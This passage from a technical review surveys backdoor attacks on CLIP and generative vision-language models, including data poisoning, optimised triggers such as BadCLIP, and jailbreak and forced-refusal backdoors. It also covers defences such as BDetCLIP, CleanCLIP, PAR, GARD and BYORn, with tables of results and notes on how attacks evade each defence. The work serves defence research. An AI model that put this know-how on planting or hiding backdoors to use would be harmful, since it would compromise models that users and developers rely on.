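| Caltech-101, Dalmatian | 0.983 | 0.775 | 0.609 | 0.770 |
| ImageNet, ant, vision transformer | 0.942 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.295 |
| ImageNet, banana, trained from scratch | 0.930 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.162 |

BDetCLIP had the best average in every row, though TeCo did better against the faint pattern on two of the ImageNet targets. Against a trigger that differs from image to image, BDetCLIP reached an AUROC of 0.927, while none of the others exceeded 0.515.

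Using true captions in the poisoned training data gave the attacker little advantage here. BDetCLIP's AUROC for attacks of this kind on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 models was between 0.931 and 0.993. Even when the training captions are true, the attacker still has to put the trigger on images of other things when the model is in use.

BDetCLIP processed 50,000 images in about three minutes. SCALE-UP took nine minutes, STRIP more than four hours and TeCo more than ten hours. When Llama 3 8B generated the texts instead of GPT-4, BDetCLIP's AUROC was 0.947 for the patch and 0.983 for the faint pattern. With Mistral-7B, it was 0.983 for the patch and 0.963 for the faint pattern.

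Fine-grained knowledge helps, but most of the detection is possible with class names and unrelated sentences. With "ant" as the target, replacing the detailed descriptions with the plain template "a photo of a..." lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.928. Replacing the altered texts with the template lowered it to 0.862.

### Where BDetCLIP can fail

#### The threshold

Taking the lowest clean score as the threshold makes the result depend on a single image. In the worked example, if the clean images included a blurred screenshot that scored 0.02, the threshold would drop to 0.02 and the dog image with the trigger would pass.

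If the n clean validation images come from the same source as the images the model will receive, a new clean image has a 1/(n + 1) probability of scoring below all of them. The defender should therefore expect to flag about 1% of clean images with 100 validation images and 0.1% with 1,000. A larger validation set reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the threshold and lets more triggered images through.

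Niu and colleagues don't report how many triggered images BDetCLIP catches at its chosen threshold. If clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.946, the average for "banana", implies that the detector would catch roughly 48% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, and 21% at 0.1%. The real detection rate may be higher, but a defender should measure it before relying on the detector. Someone who can create a few test backdoors could choose the threshold by weighing missed triggers against false positives.

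#### Similar classes and unfamiliar images

If every class is a breed of dog, the accurate descriptions all mention fur, ears and tails. A trigger that makes the model classify a beagle as a Dalmatian might leave enough of these shared features for the image to match the descriptions as a clean one would. This weakness is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested BDetCLIP on classes as similar as dog breeds. It did well on Food-101, where every class is a dish.

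Unfamiliar images could cause false alarms. A chart or a scanned letter may match none of the descriptions and so get a low score even without a trigger. The validation images should therefore include the kinds of unusual images that users submit.

#### Triggers that resemble the target

BDetCLIP assumes that a trigger has little in common with descriptions of the target. An attacker can optimise a trigger to break that assumption. Because the score is one dot product, the attacker only has to keep the triggered image's embedding on the side of one boundary that BDetCLIP classifies as clean. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to their method, but they don't test such an attack.

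BDetCLIP's AUROC fell to 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794, against the optimised patch of Liang and colleagues, which gives triggered images embeddings close to those of real photographs of bananas. By the same rough estimate, BDetCLIP would catch only about 5% of these triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected the prompt-learning attack also called BadCLIP much more easily, with an AUROC of 0.977 after a small change to the texts.

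*BadCLIP++* reports a later test of BDetCLIP and four other image detectors. They distinguished images with patch or warp triggers from clean images well, and images with BadCLIP triggers less well. On BadCLIP++ itself, whose trigger is an optimised QR-style code, they performed close to random guessing. These results come from the paper that introduced the attack, so an independent test would be useful, but the BadCLIP result agrees with what Niu and colleagues found.

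BDetCLIP detected triggered images better after the BadCLIP model was fine-tuned with CleanCLIP, with its AUROC rising from 0.694 to 0.909, even though the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning may have weakened the triggered images' resemblance to real bananas without breaking their link to the class name, though Niu and colleagues don't test this explanation. As a rough estimate, BDetCLIP would catch a third of the triggered images given to the fine-tuned model at a false positive rate of 1%.

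## Repairing a model that already contains a backdoor

A defender who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Training a replacement from scratch is too expensive for most users, so repair usually means fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of trusted data. None of the methods below requires the defender to know the trigger or the target class, but they differ considerably in how much clean data they need and which triggers they work against.

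### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

The simplest repair continues training with the ordinary contrastive loss on correct pairs. CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second loss that treats images and captions separately:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. The self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_{SS}$ has the same form as the contrastive loss, but it compares each image with altered copies of the images in the batch, and each caption with altered copies of the captions. Training pulls an image towards its own copy and away from the copies of other images. AutoAugment alters the images, for example by rotating or recolouring them, and EDA alters the captions by replacing, swapping or deleting words.

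Bansal and colleagues expect training on each modality separately to weaken the link between the trigger and the target's captions. They repaired a model using 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, 3.3% of its original training data. Based on the distances they report, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and a copy with a faint trigger rose from 0.19 to about 0.72 after the repair, close to the 0.80 of a model without a backdoor.

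The repair depends on clean data. When the same extra loss was applied during the original training on poisoned pairs, a patch backdoor still succeeded 90.7% of the time and a faint-pattern backdoor 99.2%.

### Why an optimised trigger can survive

The data used in clean fine-tuning never includes the trigger. The loss depends only on how the model embeds clean images, clean captions and their altered copies, so it doesn't directly penalise the link between the trigger and "banana". That link weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

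The side effect is often enough against a plain patch, but it is much less reliable against BadCLIP's optimised trigger. Xun and colleagues' explanation is that older triggers create a new cluster of images away from everything else, which CleanCLIP breaks up, while BadCLIP moves triggered images towards real photographs of the target. Strengthening the model's clean features would therefore leave BadCLIP's trigger in place or even support it.

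This is probably only part of the explanation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the image embeddings of a BadCLIP model in *InverTune* and found that the triggered images still formed their own cluster, separate from real images of the target class. Another likely reason is that the original CLIP model already places BadCLIP's trigger near the target, so fine-tuning that restores the model's clean behaviour wouldn't separate them.

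### CleanerCLIP: adding true and false sub-captions

CleanerCLIP, by Xun and colleagues, keeps CleanCLIP's loss and adds a third term based on fine-grained knowledge. For a small share of the clean pairs, this term uses a short, true sub-caption from the parser and a false one made by replacing the true one's adjectives, verb or nouns.

Write $x_i$ for an image, $p_i$ for its true sub-caption, $n_i$ for its false one, and $K$ for the number of pairs treated this way. The image-to-text half of the new loss is

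$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,p_i)/t_p}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x_i,p_j)/t_p}+\sum_{k}e^{s(x_i,n_k)/t_n}}$$

The other half runs from text to image. Training lowers the loss by raising the image's similarity to its true sub-caption and lowering its similarity to the false ones. (The printed formula has $n_i$ in place of $n_k$, which would count the image's own false sub-caption $K$ times. This is probably a misprint.)

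#### One caption, three replacements

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its true sub-caption, "brown dog chasing red ball", and 0.05 with the true sub-caption of one other image. The table adds one false sub-caption at a time, with invented similarities. The last two columns give the probability that the model assigns to the false text at two temperatures. Dividing this probability by the temperature gives the rate at which the penalty falls as the false text's similarity to the image decreases.

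| Replacement | False sub-caption | Similarity | Probability at 0.3 | Probability at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | wooden dog chasing striped ball | 0.27 | 39% | 39% |
| Verb | brown dog burying red ball | 0.28 | 39% | 42% |
| Nouns | brown kettle chasing red violin | 0.08 | 25% | 4% |

The model can easily reject the noun replacement because the picture shows neither object. Changing an adjective or verb leaves the dog and the ball in place, so the model has to use finer details. Xun and colleagues set both temperatures to 0.3, at which all three kinds of replacement affect training. At 0.07, the starting temperature in CLIP's training, the model would learn very little from the noun replacement.

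None of these texts mentions the attacker's target, and none of the images contains the trigger. The noun list might include "banana", but the word would then come up only about once every five epochs, because each epoch has 1,000 edited captions and a third of them get two new nouns from the list's 3,000. If the method works, it must therefore change the text embeddings more generally, so that the caption for "banana" no longer lies where the model places triggered images.

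#### Results on six attacks

Xun and colleagues began with OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. To plant each backdoor, they fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. They then ran each repair for ten epochs. These are the attack success rates on ImageNet, as percentages:

| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
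|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 91.28 | 62.14 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Faint pattern (Blended) | 68.70 | 40.45 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | 80.08 | 7.71 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 91.83 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Different trigger for each image (SSBA) | 50.08 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 1.06 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 99.27 | 96.22 | 69.87 | 17.85 |

Against BadCLIP, the attack success rate is 52.02 percentage points lower than with CleanCLIP. If the attack counts as a success whenever "banana" is among the model's ten most likely classes, the rate is 63.88 points lower, at 28.08% instead of 91.96%. The improvement is very small for the faint pattern, where "banana" stays in the top ten for 47% of triggered images.

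CleanerCLIP doesn't fully repair the BadCLIP model, since nearly one in five triggered images is still labelled "banana". It also lowered clean accuracy from 58.8% to 51.3%, while CleanCLIP lowered it to 52.6%. The test favours both repairs, because the clean pairs came from the same 500,000-pair collection that the simulated attacker used, and a real defender would usually have different data.

#### Do the structured edits matter?

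CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with false captions that resemble the true ones, short true captions, and a separate loss with its own weight and temperature. The results table compares only the full method with CleanCLIP, so it can't show whether the structured caption edits account for any difference in results.

The most relevant ablation varies the number of edited captions. For a plain patch, 50 per epoch were enough to cut the attack success rate sharply after one epoch, while BadCLIP required 2,000 to 3,000. Going from 50 to 3,000 lowered clean accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.29%. With a batch size of 64, ordinary fine-tuning already compares every image with 63 wrong captions, so adding 50 more among 500,000 pairs can't help much just by increasing the number of wrong captions. The benefit must come from the edited captions' close resemblance to the true ones or from the separate loss.

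Giving the new loss more weight also improved the defence, which is consistent with both explanations. A more direct test would keep the loss but replace each false sub-caption with a caption from another pair. The main paper's ablations don't include this test. The supplement substitutes two other text-augmentation methods, EDA and DeCLUTR, but these mainly produce texts with a similar meaning, so they wouldn't isolate the effect of false captions either. Testing adjective, verb and noun replacements separately would also help.

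### Using a segmentation model to choose the clean data

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* takes outside knowledge from an image model instead of a parser. Its method, EftCLIP, first has the suspect CLIP model list the objects in an image. FastSAM, a model that outlines objects, then searches the image for each one. If CLIP lists an umbrella and FastSAM can't find one, "umbrella" may be the attacker's target. EftCLIP also records which real objects appear in the affected images, gives those labels more weight in the clean dataset, and fine-tunes with CleanCLIP's settings.

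The check identified 87% to 90% of images with a visible patch. The repair improved only slightly on CleanCLIP. The attack success rate was 13.87% on OpenAI's CLIP, versus 17.00% with CleanCLIP, and 9.70% on a smaller model, versus 10.60%. The tests covered three visible triggers and one warp, but not BadCLIP.

EftCLIP also depends on images that contain the trigger, because clean images do not produce suspicious disagreements between the two models. It therefore suits defenders who have logged suspicious inputs better than those who have only a clean dataset.

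### PAR: moving the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP's success against common triggers may be partly due to the triggers that researchers usually test. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, point out that a standard patch or faint pattern consists of random noise, which resembles some of AutoAugment's distortions. They replaced the noise with coloured stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked". Increasing the weight on CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss barely weakened a striped patch, even at weights high enough to reduce clean accuracy. Adding stripes to the image alterations let CleanCLIP remove a faint striped trigger, but not the text trigger.

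Their own repair, PAR, doesn't rely on strong alterations. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model while the ordinary contrastive loss on clean pairs restores accuracy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}-\frac{1}{2}\left(S_I\,[S_I\le\tau]+S_T\,[S_T\le\tau]\right)$$

Here $S_I$ is the average squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the same images, and $S_T$ is the same quantity for captions. The brackets equal 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the push stops once the distance passes the threshold $\tau$. The main tests use $\tau=2.15$, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the repaired model places each image's embedding roughly at right angles to its old one.

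This loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Multiplying every image and text embedding by −1 would move them all as far as possible from their old positions, but every similarity between an image and a text would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and "banana". The evidence that training finds a better solution is therefore empirical. These are the attack success rates on ImageNet after repair with 250,000 clean pairs, as percentages:

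| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Faint noise | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faint stripes | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Faint triangles | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Text watermark | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 40.1 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

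PAR is better in every row at similar clean accuracy, but the striped patch still works about half the time, and PAR is only slightly better than CleanCLIP against BadCLIP. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy. Singh and colleagues chose their threshold using the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch, so that PAR would roughly match CleanCLIP's accuracy.

A repair that works for classification can still fail for retrieval. After PAR, the triangle trigger succeeded on 15.9% of ImageNet photographs with the vision transformer. On COCO, a caption about the target still appeared in the top five for 91.5% of triggered images.

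PAR also works with synthetic data, so the defender doesn't have to check scraped pairs. On the vision transformer, 250,000 synthetic pairs (captions with computer-generated images) cut the striped patch's success rate to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for the same number of real pairs. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, the rate was 3.7%, but ImageNet accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 54.4% after repair with real pairs.

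### Repulsive visual prompt tuning

The method of Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, also pushes the model away from its old features, but leaves the original weights unchanged. It inserts 50 learnable vectors into each of the image encoder's later layers and trains only those, about 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP has. The loss is

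$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FR}$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures classification error on a few labelled images. The feature-repelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{FR}$ is the average cosine similarity between the new and old image features across the prompted layers, and $\alpha$ is 2. Training preserves features that help to separate the classes, because removing them would raise $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$. It can remove other features, including the response to a trigger, without raising that loss.

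With 16 images per ImageNet class, the method cut BadCLIP's success rate from 99.83% to 2.76%, while CleanCLIP only cut it to 89.70%. The success rates of the five other attacks fell to 0.11% or less. The repaired model also correctly classified 53.9% of the images with BadCLIP's trigger, close to a clean model's 55.3% and far above the 4.25% after CleanCLIP. This shows that it recognized what the images showed, beyond no longer answering "banana". When the target class was removed from the tuning images, BadCLIP's success rate was still only 3.39%.

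The drawback is that the model becomes specialised. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are unusually hard to classify, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 16.8%, and the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 12.8% of the time. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 57.4%. The method therefore suits a classifier with a fixed list of classes better than a search engine that accepts any query.

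### InverTune: reconstructing the trigger first

InverTune uses trigger inversion to guide the repair. It has three steps:

1. Compute one perturbation that causes the model to misclassify many different images. The suspected target is the class whose share of the predictions rises most, $\arg\max_y\,(P_{adv}(y)-P_{clean}(y))$.
2. Search for a small mask and pattern that move images towards that class while changing their appearance and embeddings as little as possible.
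3. Find the layers and neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. Fine-tune only those neurons, so that their activations are similar with and without it, while a second loss keeps the model's answers on clean images close to the originals.

Sun and colleagues report that this cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, using a tenth of the clean data that earlier repairs needed. On ImageNet, the average reduction over six attacks was 89.88 points. The abstract gives 97.87% as the average reduction against leading attacks, but that figure equals the drop for BadCLIP alone.

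Every step of InverTune after the first depends on finding the right target. Wang and colleagues tested this with a local patch as the perturbation. On an ordinary BadCLIP model, 76% of the patched images were classified as "banana", the correct target. They then replaced BadCLIP's patch with a trigger spread over the whole image and kept the same target. This time InverTune wrongly selected "screen", and the repair reduced the attack success rate only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target, the rate fell to 3.45% with the same clean accuracy, so the wrong target explains nearly all of the failure.

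The same problem occurred with BadVision, whose trigger also covers the whole image. InverTune identified "maraca" instead of "mushroom" and left the backdoor working 55.70% of the time.

### GARD: probing with patches and whole-image changes

For each clean image, GARD, by Wang and colleagues, computes two altered versions whose embeddings are as far as possible from the original's, so it does not have to choose a target. One, the global probe, changes every pixel by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. The other, the local probe, replaces a 32 × 32 square in the centre. Each takes six optimisation steps.

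GARD then trains the model to undo the displacement. With $x^g$ and $x^p$ for the globally and locally altered images, $f$ for the image embedding, and $t$ for the caption, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}(x,t)+0.8\left[1-s(f(x^g),f(x))\right]+0.8\left[1-s(f(x^p),f(x))\right]$$

The program holds the clean embedding $f(x)$ fixed in the last two terms, so training moves the embeddings of the altered images back towards it. It computes new probes as the model changes, which lets it find weaknesses that remain after earlier steps.

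The probes don't have to match the trigger. On a BadCLIP model whose trigger was in a corner, a central patch with four times the trigger's area raised the probability of the attacker's target class more than that of any other ImageNet class. The whole-image probe ranked the target class only 147th. On BadVision, the whole-image probe ranked the target class first, and the patch probe ranked it 218th.

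The ablation confirms that GARD needs both its local and global terms. After repair, BadCLIP's success rate was 99.84% without the local term, and BadVision's was 36.63% without the global term.

#### Comparison across six attacks

Wang and colleagues compared the repairs on two versions of OpenAI's CLIP. The BadEncoder attack trains an image encoder to respond to a white square. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in percent, for ViT-B/32 and then for ResNet-50.

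| Attack | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 31.46 / 21.95 | 41.16 / 0.97 | 6.10 / 5.61 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Faint pattern | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Faint wave pattern | 7.96 / 1.18 | 43.16 / 0.17 | 9.91 / 4.86 | 0.88 / 0.45 |
| BadEncoder | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 1.04 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 77.48 / 19.97 | 19.59 / 2.50 | 4.70 / 6.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 |
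| BadVision | 18.35 / 28.74 | 11.81 / 2.10 | 55.70 / 33.45 | 0.63 / 0.05 |

GARD is the only method below 1% in all 12 settings. Its advantage over PAR is mostly on the vision transformer, since PAR never exceeds 2.5% on the ResNet-50. However, PAR's clean accuracy on the ResNet-50 is 3.7 to 5.5 points lower than GARD's.

GARD's accuracy figures benefit somewhat from its training data, 20,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, which was also used for the accuracy test. CleanCLIP and PAR trained on 500,000 web pairs. When all the methods used the same 20,000 photographs, BadCLIP still worked more than 99% of the time after CleanCLIP or PAR. However, ten epochs on 20,000 images have only a twenty-fifth as many training steps as ten epochs on 500,000 pairs, so this test doesn't separate the effects of less data and less training.

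In retrieval tests with 20,000 image-caption pairs, after repair with GARD, the BadCLIP attack worked 1.88% of the time and the wave-pattern attack 2.56%. These rates are still low, but retrieval accuracy on the wave-pattern model fell from 81.1% to 73.5%. After repair with CleanCLIP or PAR, BadCLIP worked more than 99% of the time, which is further evidence that classification tests alone can overstate how well a repair worked.

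#### Adaptive attacks and contaminated data

Wang and colleagues also tested GARD against two attacks designed to defeat it. One trained the backdoor to survive a simulated repair, and the other trained the model to react less to GARD's probes. GARD still cut the success rates of both attacks to below 1%. But the simulated repair lasted only two updates at a time, while the real one takes about 3,000, so an attacker with more computing power could try to imitate it much more closely.

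A more practical weakness is that the clean data must be almost perfectly clean. Wang and colleagues added images with BadCLIP's trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 photographs and ran the repair again:

| Poisoned images added | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82% |
| 1 | 19.03% |
| 2 | 68.68% |
| 5 | 83.08% |
| 20 | 98.80% |

Two images in 20,000 is 0.01%, the same rate as in one of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attacks on web data. A defender who took a random sample from the same poisoned collection could therefore undo most of the repair. An independent, checked source should avoid this, because stray images would be unlikely to contain the same trigger.

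### Choosing a repair

The papers' results can't be compared directly. BadCLIP's reported attack success rate after CleanCLIP ranges from about 20% to 90%, depending on the model, the data and the team that ran the test. After CleanerCLIP, the rate on a ResNet-50 is 17.85%. This is far below the 69.87% that Xun and colleagues measured after CleanCLIP, but only slightly below the 19.97% that Wang and colleagues measured after CleanCLIP on the same kind of encoder.

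The running times below come from Wang and colleagues, who used one RTX 4090 graphics card and the data amounts in their main comparison.

| Method | Clean data | Computation | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 to 500,000 pairs | 215 minutes with 500,000 pairs | Noise and warp triggers | Structured and optimised triggers |
| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 pairs | Slightly more than CleanCLIP | The same triggers, with better results on BadCLIP | Faint patterns; some of BadCLIP remains |
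| PAR | 250,000 to 500,000 pairs, real or synthetic | 148 minutes with 500,000 pairs | Faint structured triggers | Striped patches; BadCLIP |
| Repulsive prompt tuning | 16 labelled images per class | Trains 0.27% of the parameters | Classifiers with a fixed list of classes | Accuracy on unfamiliar images |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 93 minutes | Patch triggers, including BadCLIP | Whole-image triggers can hide the target |
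| GARD | 20,000 checked images with labels or captions | 43 minutes | Both patches and whole-image triggers | A few poisoned images in the clean set |

GARD looks like the best default for a defender who can check 20,000 images, though its results come from one team. With less data, it handles patches better than whole-image triggers. Using 1,000 images reduced BadCLIP to 14.6% but left BadVision at 87.6%. If the model only has to recognise a fixed set of classes and labelled images are scarce, repulsive prompt tuning is probably the better choice. One image per class nearly eliminated the plain patch and the faint pattern, but getting BadCLIP below 5% took eight.

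PAR is the most practical option for someone who has no trusted photographs but can generate synthetic image-caption pairs. CleanerCLIP adds little overhead for a defender who already has a large set of captioned images and plans to run CleanCLIP. On current evidence, though, its semantic knowledge doesn't give it an advantage over GARD or repulsive prompt tuning, which use only the knowledge in ordinary labels or captions.

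## Protecting models that generate text from images

Many generative vision-language models contain a CLIP image encoder, so repairing that encoder removes one source of backdoors. The rest of the model consists of a language model and a small projection network, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Developers usually train these two parts on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a response, and an attacker can still supply some of these examples.

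### What changes when the model writes text

An attack on CLIP succeeds when the model ranks the wrong class or caption first. A generative model writes text instead of ranking a list, so the attacker can try to make it produce an advertising phrase, a false description, a refusal to answer or a wrong answer to one kind of question.

The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_T$, the probability of the whole response is

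$$p(y\mid x,I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x,I)$$

Fine-tuning lowers the negative logarithm of this probability, which is a sum of one penalty per token. Each example's loss doesn't depend on the others in the batch, whereas CLIP learns by comparing each image with every caption in the batch.

Suppose the instruction is to describe the photograph of the brown dog. The table gives invented token probabilities from a model before it is trained on any poisoned examples.

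| Response | Probability of each word in turn | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a brown dog digging in the dirt | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.71 |
| a small boat moored in the harbour | 0.5, 0.05, 0.001, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.97 |

The word "boat" accounts for half of the false response's total penalty. The rest is ordinary English, and once "boat" is in place, the model assigns the rest a fairly high probability even though the picture shows a dog. A backdoor may therefore need to change only a few word choices.

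Without a list of classes, a finished model is also harder to test. CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger one class at a time, but a defender can't run that search for every possible sentence. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* describes an extreme case, in which the attacker poisons the training data with many different triggers and captions so that the model learns to treat a trigger as an instruction. After training, the attacker chooses a new target caption and computes a trigger for it. A defender who searches the data for one repeated target phrase may find nothing.

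### How far the threat extends

Two attacks from 2024 appear in much of the later work. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, VLOOD, in which a small visual trigger makes the model insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise correct caption. The attacker must control the training but doesn't need the victim's original training data, and can use 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned examples from elsewhere.

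Shadowcast needs only poisoned data. It changes images too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the encoder represents them as a different concept. It usually has no explicit trigger, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, though defence papers often list it among backdoors.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from three universities, gives a broader view. It tests 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and sorts the attackers' aims into five types:

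- Targeted refusal makes the model give a fixed refusal.
- Malicious injection adds a phrase to the end of a normal answer.
- A jailbreak makes the model follow harmful instructions that it would otherwise refuse.
- Concept substitution replaces one concept with another in fluent text.
- Perceptual hijack makes the model describe every triggered image as if it were one image of the attacker's choice.

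The models were fine-tuned on 20,000 clean examples and roughly 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

| Aim | Words added to the instruction | Visible patch | Faint pattern over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 97.3 / 64.3 |
| Malicious injection | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 29.9 |
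| Jailbreak | 99.7 / 100.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 95.4 / 69.0 |
| Concept substitution | 73.0 / 77.5 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 70.2 / 36.3 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4 / 99.0 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 93.8 / 72.2 |

The visible patch, which works almost every time against CLIP, mostly fails here. Even its 32.3% success rate for jailbreaks on LLaVA is below the 35.6% of harmful instructions that the original model followed without any trigger. The small number of poisoned examples may partly explain these failures, since the CLIP experiments with near-perfect patch attacks used 1,500.

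Triggers in the instruction are much more reliable than triggers in the image. When an attack combined the two, the text trigger usually dominated. A defence that examines or alters only the image could therefore miss the most effective attacks in the benchmark. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the backdoors either, since the backdoored models in the table scored within about 1.6 points of the original models on visual questions.

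Shadowcast succeeded 0% of the time on LLaVA in this benchmark, but a defence paper discussed below reports 96.4% without a defence. The results differ possibly because the benchmark updates the whole model during fine-tuning, while the other study keeps the image encoder fixed. Faint image changes computed for one version of an encoder could lose their effect once the encoder changes. A defence that stops Shadowcast in one set-up may therefore have been tested against a much stronger or weaker attack than it would face in another.

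### BYORn: replacing implausible responses

If a training example shows a dog and the response describes a boat, a pretrained model should assign that response a low probability. *BYORn*, short for "Bootstrap Your Own Responses" (Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, ICML 2026), uses this as a defence. During fine-tuning, it identifies responses that don't fit the image and instruction according to a pretrained model, and replaces them with responses that the model generates itself.

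The average penalty in the table of token probabilities illustrates the idea, though BYORn's exact score may differ. With a threshold of 1.5, the program would keep "a brown dog digging in the dirt" and reject "a small boat moored in the harbour". The model might then write "a dog digging in a garden", and fine-tuning would continue with that response.

#### Why replacement can do more than deletion

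If the dog photograph contains the attacker's trigger, deleting the example removes one instance that links the trigger to boats. Replacing the response with an accurate description also removes that link, and it trains the model to ignore the trigger. RoCLIP similarly swaps captions, but it takes them from an existing pool, whereas BYORn can write a response for the particular image and question.

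Replacement doesn't depend on where the trigger is, so it should work the same way for a patch, a faint pattern or an odd phrase in the instruction, provided that the attacker's response looks implausible. This is an advantage over methods that search the image, because text triggers are effective in *BackdoorVLM*.

BYORn can be circular in the same way as RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, since a model that has already learned the backdoor may write the attacker's text again. BYORn therefore has to start replacing text early or use an unchanged copy of the pretrained model.

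#### What the mathematical result covers

*BYORn* also connects its training rule to the population risk, which is a model's average loss over all clean data of the kind it is meant to handle. The defender can't measure this risk directly, partly because the available data contains poisoned examples. According to the paper, BYORn's objective has the same gradient as an upper bound on the risk, estimated from the available data.

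Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean risk, apart from estimation error, which is a reason to expect good performance on clean inputs. The bound alone doesn't limit what the model does when it sees a trigger, because the clean distribution contains no triggers, so evidence that BYORn stops backdoors has to come from experiments.

#### The evidence and the likely cost

Sabolić and colleagues report that BYORn consistently made models more robust and preserved their performance on clean tasks. They also report that it achieved a better trade-off between generalization and attack success than earlier defences, and that it still protected models against adaptive attacks designed to get past it. They tested it on captioning, science questions and describing the differences between two images. These are one team's results, from mid-2026, and independent tests would be valuable,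 particularly of the adaptive attacks.

The trade-off arises because developers fine-tune a model to teach it something new. A radiologist's report on a chest scan may contain terms that a general model would rarely use, and a caption may correctly name a local politician who was absent from the model's earlier training data. If the program treats these responses as implausible and replaces them with the model's own, the model doesn't learn the new material. The method probably works best when the new task is similar to what the pretrained model can already do, such as captioning everyday photographs. For a specialised task, a defender should check a sample of the replaced responses before relying on the result.

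### SRD: learning where to mask an image

*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that may already contain a backdoor. The researchers noticed that backdoored models attend unusually strongly to the trigger, and that the captions they produce often drift in meaning or read awkwardly. Their method, Semantic Reward Defense, covers parts of the training images with red squares and retrains the model on the altered images. They chose red because earlier work found that CLIP responds strongly to red circles drawn on an image.

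#### The semantic fidelity score

The defence needs a way to tell whether a mask has helped. For each image, Xu and colleagues compare the suspect model's caption with one from a clean model. A text encoder such as BERT turns both captions into vectors, and their cosine similarity gives the semantic consistency $S$. A separate language model measures each caption's perplexity, which is higher for text it finds less predictable, and the ratio of the two gives the linguistic fluency $F$:

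$$F=\frac{\text{perplexity of the clean model's caption}}{\text{perplexity of the suspect model's caption}}$$

Both numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The semantic fidelity score is their average, $0.5\,S+0.5\,F$.

Suppose the clean model writes "a brown dog digging in the dirt", with a perplexity of 40. Here are three captions that a suspect model might write, with invented values:

| Suspect model's caption | S | Perplexity | F | Fidelity score |
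|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown dog digging in the dirt | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
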